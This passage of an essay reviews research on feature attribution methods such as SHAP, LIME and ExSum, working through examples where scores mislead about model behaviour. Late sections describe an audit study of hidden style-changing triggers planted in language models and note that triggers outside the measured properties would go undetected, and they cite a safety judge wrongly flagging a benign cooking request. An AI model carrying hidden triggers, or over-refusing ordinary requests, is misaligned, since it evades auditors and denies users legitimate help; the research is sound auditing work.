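This construction needs a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood of the input, so that changes elsewhere can balance the average. It also needs a family of models flexible enough to contain pairs like $f$ and $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues call such families moderately rich, and neural networks easily qualify, but straight lines don't. If you know that the model is a straight line, you can find its slope by dividing the score by the difference between the input and the average input.

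The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a rich family. It doesn't show that scores mislead about most models. But scores can mislead about simple functions as well as ones like $g$ that may look contrived, as they do for the parabola on half of its range.

The theorem doesn't apply to methods that lack one of the two properties, but that alone doesn't make them better. The scores that Taimeskhanov and Garreau build from box models are not complete, but in their simplest version they are average outputs, which don't show what happens at neighbouring values. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a recent method for language models, is neither complete nor linear, because it only compares scores with each other. Adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing that the method computes. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, but only experiments could establish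 whether its scores predict counterfactual behaviour.

The plain gradient isn't complete either, but it does distinguish the two models, since at $x = 0.5$ it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients succeed when the claim concerns a small enough neighbourhood. But you can't tell from the gradient how small the neighbourhood has to be. The output of $g$ falls as $x$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but at $x = 0.8$ it is 0.8, well above its value at $x = 0.5$.

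### What happened with trained networks

Because a worst-case theorem could be irrelevant to the models people use, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with neural networks. The experiments covered two practical tasks: recourse, which means finding out what change to a feature would improve the model's output, and spurious feature detection, which means checking whether the model depends on something it should ignore.

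Gradients and LIME did better in some of these tests, but in others no method did. Nobody designed these networks to defeat an explanation, so the results make it harder to dismiss the theorem as one about contrived functions. They also suggest that switching to a method the theorem doesn't cover won't always help. These experiments can't establish how often scores fail in practice, and the better results for gradients and LIME show that how often they fail depends on the task and the data.

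Bilodeau and colleagues give an example of this mistake from published medical research. In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, Liu, Rizzo and colleagues studied the rules that decide which cancer patients may join a drug trial. Their software, Trial Pathfinder, uses health records to imitate completed lung cancer trials under different sets of rules. For each set, it calculates a hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of patients who did and didn't receive the treatment. The features here are the eligibility rules, and a rule's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio when that rule is added to others. The researchers took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect.

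Opposite effects may have cancelled, as in the two-feature regression described earlier. Suppose adding a rule lowers the hazard ratio by 0.1 if it is added before another rule and raises it by 0.1 if it is added after. If these are the only two rules, the first rule's Shapley value is 0, but a trial that applies both could lower its hazard ratio by 0.1 by dropping the first.

The study's practical conclusion has better support than this inference. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, a review, reports that the researchers also relaxed the rules in the imitated trials, and that the number of eligible patients doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05. That comparison tests the relaxed set of rules directly, so it doesn't depend on what a Shapley value means. But it doesn't show that any particular rule is harmless, because the researchers changed several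 at once.

### When does an explanation rule anything out?

Bilodeau and colleagues start from a given claim and look for a reliable way to test it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues use a much weaker standard. They ask whether an explanation allows any new conclusion at all about the model's other predictions.

Suppose you know what type of model a bank uses, for instance a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions. Many trees are possible. When you learn the prediction for one applicant, you can cross off every tree that would have given a different one. Call the remaining set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation lets you cross off more, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. Now draw a finite random sample $S$ of other applicants and list all the combinations of predictions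 for them that the remaining trees could produce. The explanation is informative if, for large enough samples, it sometimes shortens this list:

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

The vertical bar means we look only at what the models output on the sample. Ruling out some models isn't enough if others with the same predictions take their place.

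In one of their examples, an "explanation" that simply repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it rules out nothing that the prediction hadn't already ruled out. Another example shows how much the informativeness of a gradient depends on prior knowledge about the model. If the model is known to be linear, its output and gradient at one point determine the whole function, so the gradient is as informative as possible. If the model may have tiny wiggles on top of a straight line, the gradient at one point may reflect only a wiggle, so it becomes completely uninformative even though the function looks the same from a distance.

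Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for four sorts of explanation. Two of them, anchors and counterfactual explanations, aren't attribution scores. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 40,000 and age under 50", along with its precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same verdict as the person in question. A counterfactual explanation here can be any input with a different verdict, not just the closest one.

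| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope; any polynomial | a function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes; a polynomial with limits on its degree and coefficients |
| SHAP with independent filling | a decision tree of any depth; a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | a decision tree with a limit on its depth |
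| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree with a limit on its depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | (no such result) | a decision tree of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | a tree with a limit on its depth; a continuous function that changes at a limited rate, if the explanation includes the model's exact output for the counterfactual |
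| The closest counterfactual | (no such result) | a tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function |

The proof for gradients works like the kink in $g$. However many other inputs you check, there is a gap between them and the input you are explaining. A flexible function can bend inside that gap to produce any gradient without changing its predictions at the inputs you checked. This doesn't contradict the finding that gradients succeed on local enough claims. For any differentiable function, the gradient is right about small enough steps, but without a limit on how fast the slope changes, you can't say how small the steps must be.

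SHAP can still be fooled, although it takes in much more of the model's behaviour. With independent filling, a person's scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that person. A deep enough tree can put each of the other sampled applicants in a separate tiny region that contains none of these inputs. The tree can then predict anything for those applicants without changing the first person's scores.

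The result for sums of one-feature trees is perhaps the most surprising, because these models ought to be ideal for SHAP. Their features don't interact, so each score is exactly the feature's contribution minus the average of that contribution, the same formula that gave $x^2 - \tfrac13$. But if the tree for age can have a separate branch for every age, you can't infer anything about the contribution at 31 from the exact contribution at 30.

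Related features cause a different failure. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal in the data, and models that are constant on each cell of a grid. When SHAP fills in features independently, its scores depend partly on the model's outputs for unequal values, which never occur in the data. Changing those outputs can therefore produce any scores without changing any prediction on real data, so SHAP is uninformative even though these models are simple. The result assumes that the model's average output is zero. SHAP becomes informative if the data covers the whole grid.

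The results for anchors and counterfactuals show that a stronger explanation would have to identify a region in which the verdict is known. A perfect anchor does this, and so does the closest counterfactual, since everyone nearer to the applicant gets the applicant's verdict. An anchor with 95% precision doesn't establish the verdict for any particular person, who could be in the other 5%. In practice, software finds counterfactuals by a heuristic search that isn't guaranteed to find the closest one, so they usually don't provide this certainty either.

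Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations is still uninformative for the same rich families. For imperfect anchors, this holds as long as the rules don't overlap.

### How much do the limits on complexity help?

Every real decision tree has a limited depth, but according to Günther and colleagues, this makes SHAP informative only if the person receiving the explanation knows the limit. If a bank sends an applicant a list of scores without describing the model, the applicant cannot rule out a wide range of possible models. Günther and colleagues recommend that explanations include further information, such as how complex the model is or how stable its output is around the input.

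Even then, calling an explanation "informative" is a weak claim, because the definition only requires that the explanation exclude something. For trees of depth $K$, the proof relies on there being at most $2^K$ different outputs, and the explanation starts to exclude combinations once all of those outputs have appeared in the sample. At a depth of 20, that takes more than a million inputs. The paper describes informativeness as necessary but not sufficient, and it leaves open how much information an explanation carries and how much a person needs for a particular decision.

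"Uninformative" here refers only to what a score lets you exclude with certainty. A doctor who sees a high score for blood pressure may reasonably think it more likely that blood pressure matters for similar patients, given how trained models usually behave. The theorem doesn't refute this, because it allows for every function in the family without ranking them by plausibility. Günther and colleagues mention conclusions that hold only with high probability as a subject for future research. They also accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. They are concerned with high-stakes settings, where people expect to rely on the explanations. So far the results cover only tabular data, not text or language models.

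### Features that guarantee a prediction

Another group of critics judges scores against a logical definition of relevance. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva give one in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. A set of features is sufficient if keeping them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. The relevant features are also exactly the ones that appear in a minimal set of changes that alters the prediction, so whether a feature is relevant depends on what the model would do if the input changed.

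The two-feature regression, where the only relevant feature scores zero, comes from this line of work. A three-feature classifier in the same paper goes wrong in more ways. The first two features can be 0 or 1, and the third can be 0, 1 or 2. If $x_1 = 1$, the output is 1. If $x_1 = 0$, the output is 0, 4 or 7, depending on the other two features. For the input $(1, 1, 2)$, keeping $x_1$ at 1 guarantees the output, so $x_1$ is the only relevant feature. The average output over all inputs is $\tfrac{17}{12}$. It becomes $\tfrac53$ if you know only $x_2$, and $\tfrac12$ if you know only $x_3$ or both $x_2$ and $x_3$. Averaged over the orders of joining, the contribution of $x_1$ is

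$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13\bigl(1 - \tfrac{17}{12}\bigr) + \tfrac16\bigl(1 - \tfrac53\bigr) + \tfrac16\bigl(1 - \tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac13\bigl(1 - \tfrac12\bigr) = 0$$

| Feature | SHAP score | Relevant? | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.08 | No | 0 |
| $x_3$ | −0.5 | No | 0 |

The output changes only if $x_1$ changes, so changing $x_2$, $x_3$ or both has no effect. Someone who wanted a different output and trusted the SHAP scores would start with $x_3$.

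Because such tables of whole numbers might be criticized as unlike real models, the critics also constructed a regression on two continuous features, each between 0 and 2, whose output changes at a limited rate. For the input $(1,1)$, the relevant feature scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 0.5. Limiting how fast the output can change therefore doesn't prevent this kind of error, although it helps with some of the explanations that Günther and colleagues study.

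To repair the scores, they keep Shapley's formula and change the value function:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if keeping the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With this choice, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The last column of the table follows because a set guarantees the output exactly when it contains $x_1$. For models with continuous outputs, someone also has to choose how large a change counts as a different prediction.

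The new scores show whether a feature is relevant, but little else about what would happen if the input changed. They still give each word ½ in both the OR and AND models, so they don't show whether deleting one word would reverse the verdict. For $f(x) = x^2$ with a small tolerance, the score of $x$ is 1 at every input, so it doesn't show whether increasing $x$ would raise or lower the output. The critics themselves point out in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) that the all-or-nothing rule neglects sets of features that fall short of a guarantee. Their newer scores measure how well each feature excludes adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that get a different prediction.

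Such scores are hard to calculate. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies similar measures for databases, notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. The critics' tool, nuSHAP, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) introduced, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it also checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. The "guarantee" then means that the sample contains no counterexample, which is much weaker than the logical definition.

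*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* reports "essentially no correlation" between the nuSHAP and SHAP rankings on eleven datasets, but its results are more mixed. The measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. Its average was 0 for images of handwritten digits and 0.05 to 0.2 for several other datasets, but it reached 0.70 and 0.84 for the two decision trees. Low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things in practice as well as in constructed examples, but it can't show which ranking is more useful.

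### Were Shapley values supposed to measure relevance?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that Shapley values and logical relevance are different measures, so a conflict between them refutes neither. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses this objection. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes a claim from 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of 0. The critics argue, in part, that if researchers recommended Shapley values on that basis, it is fair to judge the scores by that claim.

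The disagreement depends on what "influence" means. Under independent filling, Shapley's theorem guarantees a score of zero to a feature that never affects the model's output. In the three-feature classifier, $x_2$ and $x_3$ affect the output whenever $x_1 = 0$, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. But someone who reads that a feature had no influence on *this* prediction will probably think of the current input, where changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ makes no difference. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the reverse, that a feature with a score of zero has no influence.

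The scores therefore do what their definition requires, as the defenders say, but the critics are right that this definition doesn't support what many people conclude from a score of zero. Still, logical relevance is not the only correct meaning of importance. A feature counts as relevant even if it matters only in combination with extreme values of several others, including combinations that never occur. In a large image classifier, nearly every pixel may be relevant in this sense, and a developer would still want to know which ones matter most.

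The critics also recommend that researchers reassess the most significant published conclusions based on SHAP. That seems too broad as well, because their proofs don't show that misleading scores are common. The conclusions that most need checking are those that depend on a score being zero or on its sign, as in the clinical-trial study.

### Querying the model

Often the simpler way to find out what a model would do with a different input is to run it on that input. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = -0.9$, one extra evaluation at −0.8 shows that the output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once the task is defined concretely, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated.

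A few hundred evaluations of the model are often enough to test whether changing the input would change the output. Suppose you want to know whether a loan decision could change if the applicant's income and debts varied within certain limits. If at least 1% of the combinations within those limits would reverse the decision, the chance that 300 random combinations all miss them is at most $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. This holds however complicated the model is and however many features it has, as long as you can draw combinations at random from the range you care about. If all 300 leave the decision unchanged, you can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the range would reverse it, although rare exceptions could still exist.

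Testing the claim directly often takes little extra computation, because estimating Shapley values also means running the model many times on altered inputs. A direct test uses the outputs that bear on the claim instead of averaging them all into a share of credit, as a Shapley estimate does.

Querying also has limits. You have to specify which inputs to test, and this can be harder than running the model. "What if the applicant earned more?" could mean a higher income with everything else fixed, or a higher income along with the lower debts that usually go with it. In a film review, changing "great" could mean deleting it or replacing it with "good" or "terrible". Choosing feature values independently can also produce impossible inputs, as it can with SHAP. With thousands of features, there are too many combinations to try without some idea of where to begin. Scores can suggest where, and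 a wrong suggestion wastes only a few evaluations.

A rejected applicant usually can't run the bank's model, but the bank could test changes and report, for example, exactly how much less debt would have led to approval with everything else the same. If it also reported how far the other details could vary before the decision went back to rejection, the applicant would have the kind of information about a whole region of inputs that Günther and colleagues find missing from ordinary counterfactual explanations.

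## Do a few explanations support a general statement about the model?

A bank that tests changes to one applicant's details learns how its model treats that applicant. Auditors and developers usually want to know how the model treats applicants in general, and many people try to infer this from a handful of explanations. In the user study in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants who saw a trend for one applicant expected it to hold for others because they assumed the model responds to a feature the same way in every case. That is true of a linear model, but not of $f(x) = x^2$, where raising $x$ slightly lowers the output at −0.9 and raises it at 0.9.

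Zhou and colleagues point out that people are more careful with claims about accuracy than with claims based on attribution scores. Nobody who sees a model classify one positive film review correctly concludes that it gets positive reviews right in general, since a random guesser would also be right half the time. Instead, people count the correct classifications in the test set, where this classifier was right about 887 of the 909 positive reviews, or 97.6%. Zhou and colleagues want the same kind of count for claims based on attribution scores, so they generalise over the scores, which can be counted, before interpreting them.

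### Rules about scores

Their framework, ExSum (short for "explanation summary"), consists of rules. Each rule has an applicability function $a$, which picks out the words the rule is about, and a behaviour function $b$, which gives the range where their scores should lie.

The conclusion that the film-review model recognises the contribution of highly positive words rested on the score of "memorable" in one review. One general version of this conclusion is that every word at least as positive as "memorable" has a SHAP score between 0.479 and 1, where 0.479 is the score of "memorable" before rounding. Positivity here means a word's sentiment rating in the dataset, which is 0.638 for "memorable".

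Three measures describe how good a rule is. Let $u$ be a randomly chosen word in its sentence, $e(u)$ its score, and $u'$ a second word chosen independently from the whole dataset. Then, apart from one small correction,

$$\text{coverage} = \Pr[a(u) = 1]$$

$$\text{validity} = \Pr[e(u) \in b(u) \mid a(u) = 1]$$

$$\text{sharpness} = 1 - \Pr[e(u') \in b(u) \mid a(u) = 1]$$

Coverage is the share of words that the rule applies to. Validity is how often the rule's predicted range contains the actual scores of those words. Sharpness is how often the predicted range would miss the score of a word picked at random, so a rule is sharp if few scores in the dataset would satisfy it. Some methods give most words a score of exactly zero, and a rule that correctly predicts zero would get a low sharpness just because zero is common. Zhou and colleagues correct for this by leaving the word's actual score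 out of the range when they calculate sharpness.

There is also more than one way to draw a random word. They first draw a sentence and then a word from it, so every sentence counts equally and a word in a five-word review counts ten times as much as a word in a fifty-word one.

Widening a rule's range can only let more scores in, so validity rises or stays the same, while sharpness falls or stays the same. A range from −1 to 1 would be right about every word, so its perfect validity would be uninformative. Validity and sharpness therefore mean little without each other. A rule written with no knowledge of the words it covers should have a validity of about one minus its sharpness, so the difference between a rule's actual validity and that baseline shows how much the rule has captured.

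| Predicted range for words at least as positive as "memorable" | Validity | Sharpness | Share of random words that would fit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.479 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 2.9 points |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% | 71.4% | 19.0 points |

From "memorable", someone would naturally infer that words at least as positive score at least as high. That rule covers 1.6% of words and is wrong about nearly all of them, since only 3.1% of those words score that high. They are still about fifteen times as likely to do so as words in general. But most of the words that score that high are less positive than "memorable", because 0.2% of all words score that high and only 0.05% (3.1% of 1.6%) are also as positive.

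To be right 90% of the time, the rule's range has to extend down to −0.01. Zhou and colleagues call this range uninformative, which is a little harsh. Strongly positive words score below −0.01 only 9.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% for all words, so the model's scores for them are rarely negative. This claim about the model is much weaker than the original one, but it held up when tested.

The other half of the original conclusion was that the model ignores stop words. If "ignores" means a score between −0.05 and 0.05, this is true of only 64% of stop words. We could not have learned that from the score of −0.02 for "for".

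### Writing a set of rules

A single rule that covers 1.6% of words isn't enough to understand the model, so ExSum combines rules into sets. When two rules cover the same word, the person writing the rules can give one precedence over the other. For example, a rule for positive adjectives can override a rule for positive words, which then applies only to the rest. The writer can also require both rules to hold. If verbs should score between −0.4 and 0.4 and strongly positive words between 0.3 and 1, a strongly positive verb should score between 0.3 and 0.4. Requiring both is risky because two rules that are each right about most of their words can produce a narrow range that fits almost none of the words they share. Zhou and colleagues never found it preferable in their studies.

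Rules can also depend on more than the word. A rule might apply only in long sentences, or only to low-confidence predictions, where the most likely class has a probability of at most 0.6. The range a rule predicts can also depend on other scores, as in a rule that the first word of a sentence scores higher than all the others.

For the sentiment study, Zhou and colleagues used SHAP scores for the RoBERTa classifier. They wrote and tuned their rules on 300 randomly chosen sentences and tested them on the remaining 1,910. For each word, they recorded its sentiment rating, part of speech, grammatical role and frequency, and whether it was part of a name. One of their examples shows why a sentiment rating alone isn't enough. In "They felt like the same movie to me", the word "same" has a nearly neutral rating of 0.028 but a SHAP score of −0.82, which is further from zero than the score of "memorable".

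A person building a rule set starts with no rules, looks at words that none covers yet, writes a rule for some of them, and repeats. A graphical tool highlights the uncovered words and those that break a rule, and it can automatically adjust a threshold to reach a target such as 90% validity. A final catch-all rule with the lowest precedence covers the remaining words.

Zhou and colleagues ended up with nine rules for the sentiment model, which together had a validity of 89.4%. A score drawn at random would have fallen within the predicted range roughly 75% of the time, so the rules cut the error rate from about 25% to about 11%. This is a real improvement, but a modest one for nine carefully tuned rules. The researchers suggest that low sharpness can reflect inconsistent behaviour by the model, not just imprecise rule-writing. If a kind of word gets strongly positive scores in some sentences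 and strongly negative ones in others, any valid rule about it has to be vague, unless someone finds what separates the two groups of sentences.

The rules did reveal things that a reader of individual explanations could easily miss, such as the stop words. According to MIT's news article on the work, another surprise was that negative words tended to affect the model's decisions more sharply than positive ones.

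The finding about stop words needs some care because lists of stop words often include "not" and "but", which a good sentiment model should use. Some of the effect of a small grammatical word may also come from how the model processes the broken sentences that SHAP uses. The rule establishes that the scores are often large, but not why they are large.

### One, ten or thirty examples

Zhou and colleagues also tested what people could learn about positive words and stop words from the usual practice of inspecting a few explanations. They chose 1, 10 or 30 sentences, either at random or by submodular pick, a procedure from the original LIME paper that selects examples which together show as many important features as possible. They consider 30 already cumbersome to inspect by hand.

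They then simulated three ways of generalising, which differ in how much people trust their expectations. Suppose the only stop word anyone has seen is "for", with its score of −0.02:

- Someone guided by belief expects stop words to score between −0.05 and 0.05 and averages that range with what they observed, giving −0.035 to 0.015.
- Someone who goes by the data takes the range that contains the middle 90% of observed scores. With one observation, this is the single value −0.02.
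- Someone who doesn't generalise beyond the word predicts that "for" will always score within 0.03 of what they saw, so between −0.05 and 0.01, and predicts nothing about other words.

All three have weaknesses that follow from how they work. The first partly repeats what the person believed beforehand. The third can cover only words that appeared in the inspected sentences. The second depends on how many relevant words there were, and a simple calculation shows how slowly it improves. If $n$ scores come independently from the same continuous distribution, the chance that the next one falls between the lowest and the highest so far is

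$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

Words at least as positive as "memorable" make up 1.6% of the total. If reviews average twenty words, a single review will usually contain none, ten will contain about three, and thirty about ten. The chance of being right about the next such word is 50% after ten reviews and 82% after thirty. Thirty explanations can therefore give a usable range for one kind of word, but the person who inspected them can't tell how reliable that range is. The nine-rule set has a similar validity for all the words in the dataset, and that validity was measured on sentences that weren't used to write the rules.

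A second study used BERT and LIME scores for paraphrase detection on a dataset of paired questions, with 500 pairs for writing rules and about 40,000 for evaluating them. In this task, a word's role depends on the other question. "Paris" supports a match if both questions contain it and counts against one if the other question contains "London" instead. A rule about individual words would miss this, but an applicability function can depend on the whole input. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rules in both studies exposed limitations of informal inspection and revealed properties of the model that are easy to overlook.

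### What a valid rule leaves open

ExSum is useful because other people can show its rules to be false. If a developer says that positive words contribute strongly, colleagues can ask which words, how strongly and how often, and then test the answers on new sentences. They can't do this with a set of highlighted examples, because the person who chose them can always find more that fit the claim.

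But a rule only summarises scores, so it leaves out whatever the scores leave out. The rule that "great" and "superb" each have a Shapley value of ½ when they occur together is valid for both the OR model and the AND model, so it can't show whether a model needs either word. Someone who concludes from this rule that the model needs these words is making the same informal inference as someone who concludes it from a single score, though with better evidence that the scores follow a pattern.

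The same applies to a claim about discrimination. Suppose female pronouns have negative scores 95% of the time in a model that ranks job applications. An auditor then has much better evidence than a single explanation that highlights "she", but still doesn't know whether changing "she" to "he" would improve an applicant's ranking.

Interactions between words cause a related problem. Imagine a small model that outputs 1 for "good", 0 for "not", 0 for an empty review and −1 for "not good". In "not good", the Shapley values are

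$$\text{good: } \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(-1 - 0) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{not: } \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(-1 - 1) = -1$$

A rule that "good" scores 0 after "not" would always hold. A reader would probably conclude from it that the model disregards "good" in that position, but deleting the word moves the output from −1 to 0. The score averages two opposite effects, and no rule about the score can separate them, even one that takes the neighbouring word into account. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rules about scores for single words don't capture interactions.

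The ExSum paper also reports that writing a rule set took about three hours. That is not much time for a medical or legal system, but few people will spend that long on an ordinary model, and somebody has to think of each rule. Two people could also write different rule sets with similar validity and sharpness and understand the model differently as a result. ExSum can measure each set, but it doesn't provide a way to choose between their interpretations.

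### Do averages over the whole dataset help?

A quicker and far more common way to generalise is to average each feature's absolute SHAP scores over many inputs and rank the features by the result. This seems to avoid the problem of unrepresentative examples. Scientists in many fields use these rankings, often to decide which features they can drop.

Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that even an average of exactly zero doesn't show that a model can do without a feature. Their example uses points on a ring, with function values found by computer, but a smaller example is possible.

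Suppose an insurer sells plans A and B only in the city and plan C only in the countryside, and each plan has a third of the customers. A model scores customers by location and plan. It gives −1 to city customers with plan A, 1 to city customers with plan B and 0 to everyone with plan C. It would give 5 to countryside customers with plan A and −5 to those with plan B, but no such customers exist.

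For a city customer with plan A, filling in missing features independently gives an average output of $\tfrac13 \cdot 5 + \tfrac23 \cdot (-1) = 1$ if we know only the plan. The average is 0 if we know only the location, and 0 if we know nothing. The SHAP score of the plan is therefore

$$\tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(-1 - 0) = 0$$

| Customer | Output | SHAP score of plan | SHAP score of location |
|---|---|---|---|
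| City, plan A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| City, plan B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Countryside, plan C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plan gets an attribution score of zero for every customer, even though it is the only feature that distinguishes the two groups in the city. Location gets all the credit, although it is the same for both groups. An analyst would still be wrong to drop the plan after inspecting every explanation in the dataset instead of just thirty.

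The model's outputs for customers who don't exist have cancelled the plan's effect on real ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that the inputs include impossible combinations too. Rural customers with plan A then make up a ninth of the inputs, with a score of 3 for the plan, and the plan's average absolute score rises from 0 to 0.67. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's average absolute score on the shuffled data is small, removing the feature has little effect. The proof also covers KernelSHAP, the most popular way of estimating the scores, regardless of how accurate its estimates are.

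This is one of the few cases where someone has stated a general claim precisely ("we can discard this feature") and proved that a particular calculation supports it. The guarantee works in only one direction, because a feature with a high average may still be dispensable on real data, for instance if another column is an exact copy of it. The counterexamples were also constructed deliberately, so they don't show how often the usual practice has misled scientists.

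Averaging doesn't make different methods agree either. In *From large language models to small logic programs*, Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) applied seven attribution methods to text classifiers on nine datasets and combined each method's scores into one overall score per word. The methods' overall scores disagreed strongly. The researchers had expected them to be similar, since the model uses the same concepts whichever method is applied, and they infer that at least one method must be unreliable. That doesn't quite follow, because methods that measure different things can disagree and all be right, and averaging over more texts doesn't change what they measure. But the disagreement does show that a general statement about the most important words depends on the method, even when it is based on many examples.

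### Rules that predict the output

ExSum's rules predict attribution scores. Several later methods use the scores only to choose a rule's components, and the rule then predicts the model's output. This removes one of the inferences that ExSum leaves open, because a rule such as "reviews with 'dull' and without 'never' are classified as negative" can be understood and tested without a theory of importance.

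GELPE, the method that Agiollo and colleagues propose, takes the highest-scoring words according to one attribution method, records which of them each text contains, and trains a decision tree to reproduce the model's predictions from that record. Each path through the tree becomes a logical rule. The researchers report that these rules often match the model's predictions closely. But agreement on ordinary texts doesn't show that the model uses the words in the rules. If "dull" and "tedious" always occurred together, a rule about "dull" would match a model that uses only "tedious".

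*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from words to concepts. Its method, GloVE, explains language models that decide whether a request is harmful. In one example, a cook asks how to cut the heads off some fish, and the judging model wrongly labels the request as harmful. A second language model suggests concepts for and against the label, such as distressing imagery and a culinary context. LIME picks out the words that mattered, here "cut off" for the label and "fish" and "cooking" against it, and a language model discards any concept that those words don't support. GloVE then groups similar concepts from many requests and turns them into general rules.

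Part of this process automates the informal step instead of replacing it. The paper describes the concepts as causally grounded, but it checks them by asking a language model whether some high-scoring words fit a concept. It does not test whether removing the culinary context from the request changes the verdict.

On seven datasets, the rules matched the decisions of one judging model, Granite Guardian, between 71% and 98% of the time, and those of the other, Llama Guard, between 57% and 97%. The highest figures need the kind of comparison that sharpness provides, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, where agreement was at least 95%, consist of harmful requests. A rule that called everything harmful would also agree with a competent judge almost every time on these datasets. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with innocent ones that sound alarming, agreement was 74% for Granite Guardian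 and 60% for Llama Guard. The rules also didn't help people much in predicting the judge's decisions. In a study with 18 participants, those who read GloVE's rules predicted correctly 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read GELPE's.

### Planted behaviour in language models

An extracted rule is hard to verify when nobody knows what the model really does. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) therefore tests extraction methods on known rules. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, received hidden instructions to change their style for certain topics. One instruction was to write several paragraphs whenever a topic was uncommon and at least moderately positive. Each model had already rated thousands of topics on eleven properties, such as commonality, positivity and controversy. The extraction methods had to recover the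 rules from a table containing only these ratings and measurements of the answers, such as length and readability.

RuleSHAP, the method that Sovrano introduces, uses average SHAP scores to decide which properties to build rules from. Its top-ranked rule exactly matched the planted rule in an average of eight out of fourteen cases (57%), compared with 31% for RuleFit, an older method. The advantage nearly disappears under a more lenient test that only requires the top rule to pick out the right topics. RuleSHAP scored 0.76 and RuleFit 0.75 on this test, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both methods did worse when the trigger was irregular, for example when an instruction applied to topics rated 1, 3 or 5 for interdisciplinarity but not 2 or 4.

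RuleSHAP also produced between 943 and 2,316 rules per model. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to decide which of them to believe. The method can't find a trigger outside the eleven properties. If a model changed its style according to the user's name, no rule about commonality or controversy would reveal it.

Sovrano also looked for rules in models without planted instructions, and tested the rules for Llama 3.1 8B on topics that hadn't been used to find them. On average, the effects went in the predicted direction for 97% of the new topics. This does test a general claim on new cases, but weakly, because it checks only whether a quantity rises or falls. Some of the rules are also unsurprising, such as the rule that positive topics get more positive answers.

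These are the closest successors to ExSum. Zhou and colleagues studied classifiers built on RoBERTa and BERT, and the newest models in the later work are several generations behind the best ones of late 2026. There is little published evidence on whether a person or a program could write valid and reasonably sharp rules about attribution scores for a current model that answers open-ended questions. Such answers have no single output, such as "positive", to attribute.

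Research on the internal parts of language models has met the same difficulty. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list findings that don't generalise as one of the field's recurring problems. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) generates rules for such parts automatically and finds that simple rules describe some parts fairly well, but that no concise description fits others.

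A rule that holds for one model may also fail for the next. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) calls this a central challenge, though it concedes that it wouldn't matter to someone who only wants to understand one model. A company that retrains its classifier every month is between these cases, because its one product is a series of different models. For this company, the three hours spent on an ExSum rule set could be worthwhile, because the rules already exist as code. It can compute scores for the new model, measure the same rules again and see which no longer hold.

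## Do readers understand the scores as intended?

Most people who use attribution scores look at a coloured sentence or a bar chart and form an impression. They may misread the scores, for instance by thinking that "great" scored higher than "memorable" in the film review. They may also read the scores correctly but draw a conclusion the scores don't support, such as that the verdict would turn negative without "memorable". A clearer display might prevent the first mistake, but it won't prevent the second, because a Shapley value doesn't show what happens when you delete the word.

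### The same colour, different ratings

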